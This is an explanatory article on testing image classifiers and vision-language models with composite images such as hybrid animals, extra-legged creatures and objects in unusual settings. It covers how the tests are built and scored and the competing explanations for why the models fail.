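# Testing image recognition with hybrid animals and other composite images

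## Image recognisers, object parts and unfamiliar pictures

Image-recognition models are computer programs that name or describe what a picture shows. Researchers mostly test them on ordinary photographs. A smaller line of work uses composite images, which are made by combining, replacing, adding or rearranging parts of an object, or by moving the object into surroundings where it does not belong. A composite whose parts or surface come from two or more species is a hybrid animal. Composite images help researchers find out what a model relies on when it gets an ordinary photograph right.

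People can correctly interpret new combinations of familiar concepts, even very improbable ones, provided the combinations follow patterns they already know. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton (2021), in *Deep Learning for AI*, count this among the advantages people had over the networks of the time. Suppose a picture shows an animal with a cat's head and a dog's body standing on the seabed. Someone who has never seen it before can still tell that the head is a cat's, that the trunk, legs and tail are a dog's, and that the head is where a head should be. They can also tell that no such animal exists and that a real cat or dog would not be standing on the seabed.

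What a model can answer about the same picture depends in the first place on the form its answer has to take.

### From pixels to a label

A classifier is a network that gives an image a score for each label in a fixed list. Its input is a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (the amounts of red, green and blue). Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers in the layer before and passes them through a simple function, usually one that turns negative values into zero. The last layer produces the scores. *Deep Learning*, a review by LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), describes training as showing the network labelled photographs, measuring how far its scores are from the desired ones, and adjusting every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The labels name only the whole object and don't mark parts such as ears or legs, so anything the network learns about those parts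 is a by-product of learning to get the labels right.

The raw numbers in the last layer can have any size. A function called softmax turns them into proportions. It raises the constant e to the power of each raw score z and divides the result by the total for all labels:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Dividing every term by the total makes the results add up to one. Designers want this because they treat the task as a choice among labels of which exactly one is right. The scores can then serve as probabilities of mutually exclusive answers, and a higher score for one label leaves less for the rest. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) give the output of a widely used classifier, ResNet-50, for a normal photograph of a cat: 71.1% tabby cat, 17.3% grey fox and 3.3% Siamese cat. The remaining 8.3% is spread over the other 997 labels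 of ImageNet, the photograph collection that supplied both the training pictures and the list of labels.

This works well for photographs of single animals but badly for hybrids. Suppose the list holds only cat, dog and fish, and the raw scores for the picture on the seabed are 2, 2 and 0. Softmax gives 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06. A blurred photograph of an animal that might be either a cat or a dog could produce the same figures. So could a picture with raw scores of −3, −3 and −5, because subtracting the same amount from every raw score doesn't change the proportions. The list has no entry for "cat in front, dog behind", and none for "no such animal". A designer can drop the requirement that the scores sum to 1 and score each label separately, so that cat and dog can both score high, but the output still doesn't show which part belongs to which animal.

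### How information travels across the image

The cat's head and the dog's tail are far apart in the picture. A network can respond to how they fit together only if it combines information about both at some point in its computation, and the two main designs do this in different ways.

A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called filters, over an image. Each filter responds strongly wherever the patch beneath it matches a certain pattern. Its weights are the same at every position because a pattern can appear anywhere in a photograph. Pooling layers then merge neighbouring responses, typically by keeping only the largest, so that a small shift of the pattern makes little difference. With each round of filtering and pooling, a single response depends on a larger area of the original image, called its receptive field. The receptive field grows from the size of the filter in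 the first layer to much of the picture in the last layers. The network therefore combines information about an animal's head and tail only in later layers, after pooling has made their positions less precise.

LeCun and colleagues present this tolerance as a strength, because two photographs of a Samoyed in different poses should get the same label even though they may differ in nearly every pixel. Kayyam (2026), in the position paper *CNNs Don’t See Shape*, treats it as a defect, arguing that pooling discards the precise spatial relations that make up an object's overall shape. The two accounts agree about the mechanism but disagree about what is lost, and photographs of normally built dogs are a poor way to settle that disagreement.

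A transformer starts by cutting the image into square patches. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into patches 16 pixels wide, yields 196 of them, and the network turns each into a vector, or list of numbers. Self-attention then combines information across patches. Bengio and colleagues explain this using three vectors computed for each patch, called a query, a key and a value. The network multiplies a patch's query with the keys of all the patches to get match scores, normalises the scores to add up to one, and uses them as weights in an average of the values. A patch on the head can thus draw on a patch on the tail in the very first layer. Self-attention alone ignores order, so each patch would receive the same mixture if the patches were shuffled. Designers therefore add a code for its position to each patch's vector. This lets the transformer represent where things are, though training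 determines how far the final label depends on position.

### Models that answer in words

A vision-language model takes images and text together and answers in words. *Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) outlines the typical layout. An image encoder, often a transformer of the kind just described, turns the picture into a sequence of vectors. A smaller component, the projector, converts these vectors into the format a language model uses for words. The language model then takes in the converted vectors along with the question and writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

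The language model also uses softmax, which at every step spreads a total probability of one over its vocabulary. But it can string tokens together, so it can at least answer "a dog with a cat's head, which does not exist". Generating text also brings a complication that classifiers do not have in the same form. The language model has learned from a great deal of text that dogs have four legs, so "four" is a likely next word after a question about a dog's legs, whatever the picture shows. Researchers call such learned expectations about a kind of object "prior knowledge". A correct answer about an ordinary dog may come from the image, from prior knowledge or from both.

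### What the tests vary

A part is a nameable component of an object, such as a head, a leg or a wheel. In *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016) describe a semantic part as a region of an object that a person can interpret. How finely to divide an object is partly a matter of choice. In *Object-Centric Learning for Part-Whole Hierarchies*, Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues (2026) note that a chair can count as one object, as a back, a seat and legs, or as many small surfaces and edges. Animals make convenient test objects because most people divide them in much the same way. The configuration of an object is the arrangement of its parts relative to one another, so two pictures can contain the same parts and differ in configuration.

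Texture means local surface pattern, such as fur, stripes or wrinkled skin. Geirhos and colleagues define it more precisely as an image region whose statistics stay the same from place to place, so a picture filled with bottles counts as a texture even though a single bottle is an object. They define shape as all the contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form, including those inside its outline. The setting is everything around the tested object, both the background and any other objects in view.

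An image is out-of-distribution when it differs from a model's training images in a specified respect. Researchers usually split a collection of photographs at random into a training set and a test set, so the two sets share the same regularities. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses a toy problem to show why such a test may not reveal which rule a network has learned. The network has to tell stars from moons. In all the training pictures, the stars are at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are smaller and at the top left or bottom right. The network can therefore solve the problem by using shape, location or the number of white pixels. All three rules also work on the test set because it has the same regularities. Telling the rules apart requires pictures that break a regularity, such as stars in the places where moons used to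 be.

Naming the respect in which a picture is unfamiliar matters more when testing recent models than older ones. Anyone can look up what the ImageNet training set contains. But a model trained on billions of pictures from the web was probably trained on some fantasy art and doctored photographs, and outsiders can rarely check whether these included a cat-headed dog.

Another drawback of the seabed picture as a test is that both the animal's parts and the setting are unusual, so either could cause a wrong answer. To find the cause, researchers use counterfactual images, which differ from an ordinary counterpart in one chosen respect. *From Perception to Integration* (2026) describes matched pairs of images that differ only in the feature that determines the right answer. For the seabed picture, a tester would compare a picture of the cat-headed dog on a lawn with one of an ordinary dog on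 the same lawn, and would test the effect of the seabed separately with an ordinary dog.

### The belief that networks assemble objects from parts

For a long time, the standard account of deep networks was that they recognise objects by combining simpler features. As LeCun and colleagues described it in 2015, the first layer responds to edges, the next to small arrangements of edges called motifs, later layers to combinations of motifs that correspond to parts of familiar objects, and the last layers to objects as combinations of those parts. Geirhos and colleagues called this the shape hypothesis and also found it in the work of the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte.

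The most concrete account of how a network recognises objects from their parts is *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which traced the connections between individual units in a convolutional network called InceptionV1. It describes a dog's head built up from eyes, snout, fur and tongue, and a car unit that responds to windows in the upper part of its field and wheels in the lower part. In this account, the arrangement of the parts matters as well as their presence. Olah and colleagues note that the network could have managed with a much cruder unit that responds to eyes, fur and snout in any arrangement.

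Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues objected in 2016 that claims about parts inside networks rested mostly on casual inspection of a few images. Olah and colleagues themselves wrote that the field was divided, with a sceptical literature holding that networks rely mainly on texture and other local structure. By 2021 LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, who wrote the 2015 review, were discussing networks that recognise objects by the geometric relations between their parts as a way to improve on existing ones, which fits poorly with the idea that ordinary networks already did this.

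Finding units that detect object parts also doesn't show how the network uses those parts to choose a label. A network may well contain a reliable detector for dogs' heads while its final label hardly depends on the head, or depends on the head but not on its position. With composite images, the tester instead changes the parts and records the effect on the label.

### Four kinds of composite

Geirhos and colleagues made a picture with the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. In a photograph of a real cat, the outline and fur match the same label, so a network that used only the fur could score as well as one that used only the outline. In the composite, the outline and skin match different labels, so the network's answer is evidence of which one it weighted more. A picture of a cat's head on a dog's body gives the same kind of evidence about two groups of parts. *VisionTrap* (2025)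 includes pictures that fuse animals with inanimate objects.

Another method keeps all of an object's parts but rearranges them, as in a dog whose head grows from the wrong end. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) makes such pictures by prompting an image generator for a "surreal industrial design prototype" of an object with one component mounted in an impossible position. A companion picture, generated from the same random starting point, has the component in its normal place. Comparing the two tests whether a network uses the arrangement of parts. Ordinary photographs can't test this because their parts are always in the normal places, so a network that ignored arrangement would do just as well. An unchanged label is not necessarily a mistake, though, since a person might also still call the rearranged animal a dog, and the scoring has to allow for that.

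Testers can also alter the number of parts. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) uses birds with three legs and mammals with five; Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, use a rabbit with four ears and a car with six wheels. The usual number of a part, such as two ears for a rabbit, is its canonical count. When a picture shows the canonical count, a model gives the same correct answer whether it counts the ears or relies on what it has learned about rabbits, so accuracy on such pictures cannot distinguish the two methods. When the rabbit has extra ears, the two methods give different answers. Alzahrani and colleagues deliberately keep most of the numbers small, because models miscount large collections for reasons unrelated to expectation. An answer of "two" for a picture of four ears is hard to attribute to poor counting.

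The last kind of picture keeps the object whole but puts it in an unusual setting. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* gives the example of a cow on a beach. Cows in photographs mostly stand on grass, so a classifier that relied on grass to identify them would do well on any test set from the same source. Adding more photographs from that source would not expose the problem, because most of the cows in them would also be on grass.

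## How composite-image tests are built and scored

The simplest way to make a composite image is to cut an object out of one photograph and paste it into another, such as a cow onto a beach. Testers can also transfer the surface of one object onto another, rearrange pieces of an outline, or have an image generator draw the scene. Each method leaves its own marks on the picture, and a model may respond to those marks instead of the intended change.

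### Cutting and pasting

To cut out an object, a tester needs a mask, which records the pixels that belong to the object. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, used existing masks for ImageNet photographs to build a library of 12,321 cut-out objects. They also erased the object from 1,137 photographs and filled the holes with an inpainting program, which generates plausible background. Without manual guidance, the program often produced duplicated textures or remnants of the old object, so they hand-picked the region to erase and inspected every result. Any object can go into any scene, which allows about 14 million combinations.

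Pasting an object into different scenes leaves the object itself almost unchanged, so a different answer must come from the surroundings or from the join. The join is rarely clean. *Semantically-Guided Domain Randomization for Industrial Object Detection in Low-Image-Budget Regimes* (2026) lists the usual faults as mismatched light direction, shadows and colour tone, and errors in scale or perspective. Seams that look minor to people still affect networks. In *Cut, Paste and Learn* (2017), object detectors trained on directly pasted pictures performed poorly, and training them on several versions of each scene, blended in different ways, raised their average precision by 8 points. Blending smooths the edge, but some forms of it also change the lighting on the object, so the object varies more from scene to scene.

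In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) controlled for the seams left by pasting by comparing two sets of pictures that both had them. In one set, they pasted each object onto the background of another photograph of the same class, for example a dog onto the background of a different dog photograph. In the other, the background came from a random class. ResNet-50, sorting pictures into nine broad groups, got 96.2% of the original photographs right, 82.3% of those with a same-class background and 76.3% of those with a random one. Accuracy fell by 13.9 points even with a same-class background, so a tester who compared only the originals with the random-background set would wrongly blame the change in background class for the full 19.9-point drop.

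Bersch and colleagues used statistics to address the same problem. They ranked objects by how much they differed from the scene's original object, and accuracy fell by 14.46 percentage points from the closest objects to the most distant. Their method makes most objects about half as wide or tall as the scene and places them at random, so a beetle can be as large as a bus and either can appear in mid-air. These oddities don't explain the fall, because they were no more common among distant pairs. None of the 18 properties measured, including size and position, had a correlation above 0.027 with distance. Accounting for measurements of the seams barely changed the estimated fall. But some cut-outs are harder to recognise than others, and this did affect the result. Accounting for it, along with placement and background, reduced the fall to 9.93 points.

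### Style transfer

Geirhos and colleagues could not have made their elephant-skinned cat by pasting. They used style transfer, in which a program adjusts a picture until a network's responses to it match one photograph in content and another in style. Content means the responses at each position. Style means how strongly pairs of filters respond together, anywhere in the picture. If F_i(x) is the response of filter i at position x, the style of a picture is the table of all the values

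G_ij = Σ_x F_i(x) F_j(x)

The sum runs over all positions, so it loses information about where each pattern occurs. The elephant's skin can therefore spread over the cat without the elephant's outline.

The separation is imperfect because filters also respond to colours and short stretches of contour. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) points out that the "texture" in these pictures therefore includes colour and fragments of shape. The tester also can't set how much of each source image survives, as Kim, Lee and colleagues note in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026). In one picture, elephant skin covers a keyboard so thoroughly that the keyboard is unrecognisable. The researchers asked 88 people to name the shape or the texture in such pictures and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when everyone agrees and 0 when agreement is no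 better than chance. Kappa was 0.73 for shapes and only 0.29 for textures. If people can't identify a texture either, a network's failure to respond to it is weak evidence that the network prefers shape.

The usual score for these pictures compares shape matches with texture matches and ignores all other answers, so a network with 8% shape matches and 2% texture matches gets the same score as one with 80% and 20%. The ignored answers can be the majority. When Kim and colleagues let ImageNet-trained convolutional networks choose from the full list of labels, the top label matched the shape in 4% of the pictures and the texture in 21%, so about three-quarters of the answers matched neither. Shortening the list of labels can also create matches. If a network's first three choices are rabbit, cat and dog, in that order, and the tester allows only cat and dog, the recorded answer is cat. *Visual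 Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) also found that removing the texture from the background alone makes networks look more inclined towards shape.

In their own test, Kim and colleagues show shape and texture in separate pictures and score the rank of the right label in the full list, giving 1 for first place, 1/2 for second and 1/100 for hundredth. This measures how well a network can use each cue alone. They also consider it a sounder measure of preference, which is more debatable, because a network that can use both cues might still follow one of them whenever they conflict, and this would show only with a picture that contains both.

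### Rearranged silhouettes

Filling in an object with black removes its texture, its colour and the contours inside its outline. *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* suggests that losing the inner contours changes the task. A network trained on photographs probably treats an outline no differently from a fold or a stripe, so the outline may matter more when it is the only contour left. Good performance on silhouettes shows that a network can use outlines, but not how much it uses them in photographs.

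*Deep Learning Models Fail to Capture the Holistic Nature of Human Shape Perception* (Baker, 2022) used silhouettes in three versions: whole, fragmented and "Frankenstein", with the pieces rejoined in the wrong arrangement. The fragmented version alone would be hard to interpret, because breaking up an outline both separates the pieces and changes their arrangement. All silhouettes make parts ambiguous. Two legs can merge into one, and a head turned towards the viewer may look like just a bump, so even people may be unable to tell what has moved.

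### Generated and edited pictures

An image generator can draw a dog with an extra leg whose light, shadow and fur match the rest of the picture, so there is no seam. But it is hard to get the generator to draw the leg at all, since generators also tend towards what is normal. For *CDH-Bench*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) therefore wrote prompts that specified "exactly" a certain number of parts, listed them from left to right and described each one in detail. For *Vision Language Models are Biased*, a language model named 100 well-known animals, an image generator drew each from the side, and the same generator then added one leg. The researchers kept only pictures in which the number of legs was clear, which left 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals.

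A generator may also make unrequested changes, such as altering the animal's pose, or produce a part that could be either a leg or a tail. Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) reduced this risk in *Pixels Versus Priors* by editing photographs with conventional image processing. To make a blue strawberry, they masked the strawberry and changed only its hue, which left the texture and shading intact. To make a fly larger than a strawberry, they resized the cut-outs and placed them on a common dashed line, because a large fly might otherwise look like a normal fly close to the camera. Recolouring and resizing are precise, but they cannot add body parts, such as a fifth leg on a dog.

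### The CounterCount pipeline

CounterCount, the collection with the four-eared rabbit, combines image generation with human checking. Alzahrani and colleagues start by choosing a subject and a part whose usual number is widely known, such as a rabbit's ears. Nano-Banana, an image generator, draws the ordinary picture. They then ask it to change the number of ears while keeping the viewpoint, lighting, background and identity of the animal the same. A person checks that both pictures are realistic and that the altered part is plainly visible. If not, the generator is run again. This produced 554 pairs from 1,003 pictures, because some ordinary pictures appear in more than one pair.

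The next step records where the evidence is in the picture. A segmentation program called SAM outlines the whole rabbit, and a person draws a box around the altered ears. The pixels inside both the outline and the box are the ears. Researchers can then blur everything else, or measure how much attention weight a model gives to the ears.

Each question follows a fixed template, as in "How many ears does this rabbit have?" In the open-ended version, the model completes a sentence with the number and the name of the part. In the multiple-choice version, it picks from the true count, the canonical count and two other numbers chosen by rule. If the true and canonical counts differ by more than one, one of the extra options is midway between them, rounded down, and the other is one above the larger. For a rabbit with four ears, the options are two, three, four and five. Their order is random so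 that a tendency to pick the first option isn't mistaken for correct counting.

A text search finds the number in the model's answer. If an answer contains several numbers, Alzahrani and colleagues prompt the tested model to identify its final answer, and they include the correct count in the prompt. This is a weakness because it could lead the model to choose the correct count when its original answer was unclear, but it affects only answers with more than one number.

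### Why testers use pairs and avoid yes/no questions

A model may answer wrongly about the four-eared rabbit because it doesn't recognise rabbits, misreads the question, or counts poorly. If it answers the same question correctly for the ordinary rabbit, the first two causes become unlikely. Poor counting remains possible, because a model that knows rabbits have two ears can answer correctly for the ordinary rabbit without counting.

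The comparison is more reliable when the two pictures match closely apart from the feature being tested. In CounterCount, the ordinary picture comes straight from the generator and only the altered one is edited, so any traces of editing appear only in the altered pictures. Redrawing the ears without changing their number would provide a control equivalent to the same-class backgrounds used by Xiao and colleagues.

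Yes/no questions are easy to score, but some vision-language models say yes to almost anything. Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, found that LLaVA-1.5, a model from 2023, answered yes more than 90% of the time on three of several question sets, although yes was right only about half the time. *VaPR* (2025) reports the same tendency in Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL. Suppose a tester shows such a model a five-legged dog and asks whether the animal has four legs. If the model says yes, the tester can't tell whether it relied on prior knowledge that dogs have four legs or would have said yes to any number.

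Asking the same yes/no question about both pictures in a pair doesn't show whether a model is relying on prior knowledge or just always saying yes. Chen and colleagues, for example, ask whether a mouth has two rows of teeth and not three. The right answer is yes for the ordinary picture and no for the altered one. A model that always said yes would get every ordinary picture right and every altered one wrong, and we would expect the same of a model that relied on prior knowledge. Their multiple-choice questions don't have this problem. Chan and colleagues use pairs of yes/no questions with opposite right answers, and give credit only if the model gets both right. Always saying yes then scores 0%, and guessing at random scores 25% on average.

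The wording of the question matters in other ways. *Vision Language Models are Biased* criticises earlier tests for including the expected answer in the question, such as asking whether the mouse is smaller than the cat when the picture shows a mouse larger than the cat. "How many legs does this animal have?" doesn't suggest a number. Changing a single word can also change the right answer. Golovanevsky and colleagues show a blue strawberry and ask either what colour this strawberry is (blue) or what colour most strawberries are (red).

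### How people provide a baseline

Testers ask people the same questions to check that the pictures are readable. Alzahrani and colleagues recruited candidates through a crowdsourcing platform and required them to get at least 87.5% of their answers right in a trial based on ten pictures, six of them altered. For each picture, 25 people who qualified then answered the multiple-choice question. They could view each picture for at most 25 seconds. The majority answer counted as the human answer and was right for 97.5% of the altered pictures.

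That figure shows that a group can identify the pictures, but it may overstate how well one person does, because voting cancels out individual mistakes. If each person were right 70% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority vote of 25 people would be right for about 98% of the pictures. Each model answers alone, without a vote. The participants had also seen altered animals in the trial and so knew to expect them, while the models were not warned about them in the main test.

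The answer format can affect people's responses too. In the experiments with style-transferred pictures, participants answered by choosing icons, and *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* argues that this may have encouraged them to match outlines when unsure.

### Accuracy and bias rate

An answer about an altered picture can give the visible count, the canonical count or some other number. If there are N pictures, C answers with the visible count and K answers with the canonical count, then

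accuracy = C / N

bias rate = K / N

Suppose that out of 100 answers, 50 are correct, 40 give the canonical count and 10 are wrong in some other way. The accuracy is 0.50 and the bias rate is 0.40. Chen and colleagues instead divide the canonical answers by the number of wrong answers and call the result the commonsense collapse rate, which here is 40/50, or 0.80. A model with 95 correct answers, 4 canonical ones and 1 other error would also get 0.80, although its bias rate is only 0.04. The collapse rate measures the share of a model's errors that are canonical, while the bias rate also depends on how often the model is wrong.

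A model with no prior knowledge that guesses randomly among four options gives the canonical count a quarter of the time, so its bias rate is 0.25 and its collapse rate is one third. Small edits can also make the cause of an error unclear. A model that overlooks one leg of a five-legged dog answers "four", and so does a model that never counts. Changing one tail to three distinguishes these errors better, because a model that missed one tail would answer "two".

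### Judging generators of hybrid animals

Hybrid animals are harder to check than leg counts, because someone has to decide whether a head looks like a lion's. In *Chimera*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a generator that takes whole photographs and combines named parts of them, such as the head of a lion and the body of a horse. To train it, they listed 464 pairs of a part and a subject, put two to four pairs in each prompt, and had another generator draw 37,000 pictures, which they did not filter.

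A measure called PartEval scores the generated pictures in three stages. First, a vision-language model describes the requested part as it appears in the reference photograph: what object it belongs to, its colour, its texture and its position relative to other parts. The second stage turns this description into questions. In the third, Google's Gemini-Flash answers the questions about the generated picture, and each confirmed feature earns one point. The generator's score is the average over all the pictures, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

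Singh and colleagues also had people rate pictures from 0 to 10 and rescaled those ratings in the same way. For vehicles combined from two sources, PartEval gave the rival generators OmniGen2 and λ-ECLIPSE 0.71 each, while people gave them 0.76 and 0.31. For animals combined from three sources, PartEval put pOps first with 0.62, while people gave it 0.29 and preferred Chimera. The researchers note that PartEval's scores are generally too high and separate the generators poorly. A grader that tends to answer yes would produce this pattern, since each yes earns a point.

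Using one model to check whether another has drawn the requested parts is circular, because composite images are supposed to test whether vision-language models can report unusual parts. If a tester asks for a horse with a lion's head, the generator may draw an ordinary horse and the grader may pass it. A model that later correctly describes the picture as a horse is then marked wrong. The grader may also reject good hybrids because it fails to recognise them. This leaves only the pictures that such models find easy, so the test overstates their ability. Using a grader from a different company helps only if the two models make different mistakes. Human checking avoids the circularity, but while it takes a modest amount of work for a few hundred pictures, it takes a considerable amount for 37,000.

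### An invented example with eight kinds of picture

Suppose a tester has pictures of all eight combinations of two heads, two bodies and two settings. The tester shows a classifier many pictures of each combination and records how often its top label is "cat". All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Head | Body | At home | On the seabed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Cat | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Cat | Dog | 0.60 | 0.40 |
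| Dog | Cat | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Dog | Dog | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The head effect is the average change in the rate when a cat's head replaces a dog's and the body stays the same. At home it is

[(0.96 − 0.30) + (0.60 − 0.02)] / 2 = (0.66 + 0.58) / 2 = 0.62

The body effect is the average change when a cat's body replaces a dog's and the head stays the same:

[(0.96 − 0.60) + (0.30 − 0.02)] / 2 = (0.36 + 0.28) / 2 = 0.32

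The head therefore influences the label about twice as much as the body does. But the classifier may be responding to the fur on a cat's face or the shape of its eyes rather than recognising a head as a head, and might output "cat" just as often if the face were on the animal's flank. The tester would have to move the head or change its surface to find out. The body effect shows that the label doesn't depend on the head alone, but it doesn't measure error, because neither "cat" nor "dog" is the correct label for a hybrid.

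The setting effect is the average change from home to seabed over the four kinds of animal:

[(0.80 − 0.96) + (0.40 − 0.60) + (0.20 − 0.30) + (0.02 − 0.02)] / 4 = (−0.16 − 0.20 − 0.10 + 0) / 4 = −0.115

With 100 independent pictures of each kind, the standard error would be about 0.03, so chance is unlikely to explain the result. Seams could still explain it, unless the tester had also pasted the animals into the home scenes. The average also doesn't show how the head and body effects change with the setting. On the seabed the head effect is [(0.80 − 0.20) + (0.40 − 0.02)] / 2 = 0.49, down from 0.62, while the body effect falls only from 0.32 to 0.29. We can't tell from these rates whether the classifier is worse at detecting a cat's head under water, or detects it equally well but gives more weight to the water when choosing a label.

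The zero for the ordinary dog shows only that the seabed didn't change the rate of "cat". The classifier might label almost every dog at home "dog" and almost every dog on the seabed "seal", and the rate of "cat" would stay at 0.02. To detect that change, the tester would have to record the other labels too.

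## Three explanations of why models fail on composite images

When a model calls a cat-headed dog a cat, or counts four legs on a dog with five, the error may have arisen at any of several stages in processing the image. Researchers have proposed three explanations. The local-features view is that networks detect fur, eyes, edges and scenery but don't represent how an object's parts fit together. The training view attributes the failures to the pictures and tasks that networks learned from, and partly to the tests themselves. The prior-knowledge view, which concerns vision-language models, is that these models detect the odd part but answer from what they have learned about that kind of object.

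### Networks as collectors of local features

In *Deep Nets*, Yuille and Liu (2018) compare the filters of a trained network to a dictionary of templates. The network plausibly chooses its label based on which templates match. It can store an enormous variety of patterns and interpolate between them, so it can handle a dog in a pose between two from the training photographs. Yuille and Liu doubt that it can go much beyond the patterns it was trained on, which recognizing a cat's head on a dog's body would require.

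Yuille and Liu's main argument is that every new factor multiplies the number of possible pictures, which they call a combinatorial explosion. A graphics program that draws a single object might have 13 settings, such as camera position, lighting and surface. If each setting can take 1,000 values, the program can draw 1,000^13, or 10^39, different pictures. By comparison, a person sees roughly a billion images a year, counting 30 a second.

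The same thing happens with hybrid animals. Suppose an animal has four part slots (head, trunk, legs and tail) and any of 20 species can fill each one. That gives 20^4, or 160,000, possible animals, of which only 20 are unmixed. Placing all 160,000 in each of 50 settings gives 8 million combinations. A training set with every unmixed animal in every setting would cover 1,000 of these, or one in 8,000. Adding a 21st species would create another 34,481 animals.

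A learner that stores the parts separately can handle these numbers, because it needs only 80 parts, 50 settings and some rules for combining them. Yuille and Liu call this principle compositionality and think it will probably be part of the solution. Their example is a compositional program from 2017 that was good at reading CAPTCHAs, the pictures of distorted and overlapping letters that websites use to keep out automated visitors. Its part detectors proposed letters, and a later stage accepted or rejected each one depending on whether it helped explain the whole picture, including which letter covered which. Deep networks of the time did much worse. Yuille and Liu admit that compositional models are hard to learn, since the program has to discover both the parts and the rules, and researchers don't agree on what the rules should look like.

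The explosion also makes failures easy to miss in testing. If a tester drew 10,000 pictures at random from the 8 million, the measured accuracy would be within about one percentage point of the true average. But suppose the model always fails on animals with a cat's head and a horse's trunk. With 20 kinds of legs, 20 tails and 50 settings, there are 20,000 such pictures, or 0.25% of the total. The sample would contain about 25 of them, which would hardly affect the score. A test set of ordinary photographs would contain none. Yuille and Liu therefore want testers to look for the worst cases, as engineers look for the weak points of an aircraft, instead of averaging over a sample.

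The argument shows that no collection of pictures can cover every combination, but a network might still recognize the combinations it has missed if training leads it to represent heads, trunks and settings separately. Yuille and Liu call it an open question whether networks can learn to separate visual properties this way. They also say that the known failures are not necessarily "deal-breakers", and expect networks to do very well on medical scans, where the pancreas is always close to the duodenum.

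One piece of evidence that networks rely on an object's surroundings is a photograph of a monkey in a jungle with a guitar pasted in. The network identified the monkey as a person and the guitar as a bird, presumably because people hold guitars more often than monkeys do, and birds are more common than guitars in jungles. *Limitations of Deep Learning for Vision, and How We Might Fix Them*, in The Gradient, adds an example from early caption-writing programs. Giraffes in the training pictures always appeared near trees, and the programs failed to mention a giraffe without trees even when it dominated the picture.

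The psychologists Nicholas Baker, Philip Kellman and two co-authors reached a similar view by studying outlines. In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, they proposed that networks respond to short stretches of contour but not to overall shape. For one test, they simplified the outline of a bear silhouette to mostly straight lines. People still recognise the bear, but the network's top guesses included a warplane, a stretcher and a couch, and no other four-legged animal. Real bears have no straight edges, so a system that compared only short stretches of contour would match the silhouette to manufactured objects.

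Baker and Kellman noted that a network that makes such errors may prefer texture and still contain usable information about shape, which they call the latency problem. To show that the information is missing, researchers need pictures that destroy the overall shape and preserve the local contours, or the reverse. Baker and Kellman also left open whether different training could teach a network to use overall shape. Baker later worked with James Elder on the rearranged silhouettes known as Frankensteins, and Elder warned in a York University announcement that the difference from human vision could be dangerous in real-world applications. Baker, Cutler and colleagues still describe networks as more biased towards texture in a 2026 conference abstract, *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, though they note that many tests have examined only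 outer contours and ignored the shape information in shading and inner contours.

Some early evidence pointed the other way. Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, found that networks trained only on ordinary photographs became sensitive to small differences in shape and could account for people's judgements of shape. Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, warn against reading too much into such successful predictions. You can predict the time on a mechanical clock perfectly from a digital one, even though the two work in different ways. Many of the image sets used in these comparisons vary in shape, colour and texture at once, so a network could predict people's responses to faces from skin colour while the people were responding to shape. Bowers and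 colleagues ask for experiments that change one feature at a time, and argue that networks account for almost none of the findings psychologists have obtained that way.

The clock comparison only partly answers Kubilius and colleagues, because detecting sensitivity to small changes in shape already involves changing the shape. Baker and Kellman make a stronger objection, that earlier tests had not separated local shape from overall shape. A mismatch with human vision isn't conclusive either, because a network could represent parts and their relations differently from the way people do.

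Kayyam makes the strongest claim about the cause, but limits it to purely feed-forward convolutional networks, in which information flows only from the image towards the label. Kayyam argues that these networks rely on texture because of their design, so more data won't fix the problem. Retraining on altered pictures changes a network's behaviour but not the underlying mechanism, so the preference for texture returns when the pictures change again. In the abstract, headed *Position*, Kayyam adds that apparent evidence that networks use shape typically reflects reliance on local fragments. The proposed remedies include capsule networks, which encode where a part lies relative to the whole, and feedback connections that could help a network group contours and separate an object from its background.

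Kayyam's own experiment supports this only in part. The training pictures showed squares filled with stripes and circles filled with dots, so either shape or texture was enough to get the label right. When Kayyam swapped the textures, the networks' answers followed the texture. With the same data and training procedure, a convolutional network redesigned so that fewer units stayed active relied more on shape, which is good evidence that design matters. But the improvement didn't carry over to textured digits and clothing. And every kind of network tested, including one without convolution, did better with texture alone than with shape alone, so it is hard to attribute this preference to convolution.

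Some researchers who hold the local-features view now ask which network designs come closer to human vision. In *Hierarchical abstraction drives human-like 3-D shape processing in deep learning models*, Fu, Kellman and Lu (2026) compared people and networks on objects drawn as scattered points in three dimensions. They expected the networks to process overall shape only to a limited extent, but as their title indicates, they credit hierarchical abstraction, a feature of network design, with making shape processing more human-like.

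### Networks as products of their training

To label an ordinary photograph of an animal, a network seldom needs to use the way the head joins the body, because the fur alone can be enough. On the training view, this explains much of what the psychologists found, and it implies that networks will use other information once the task requires it.

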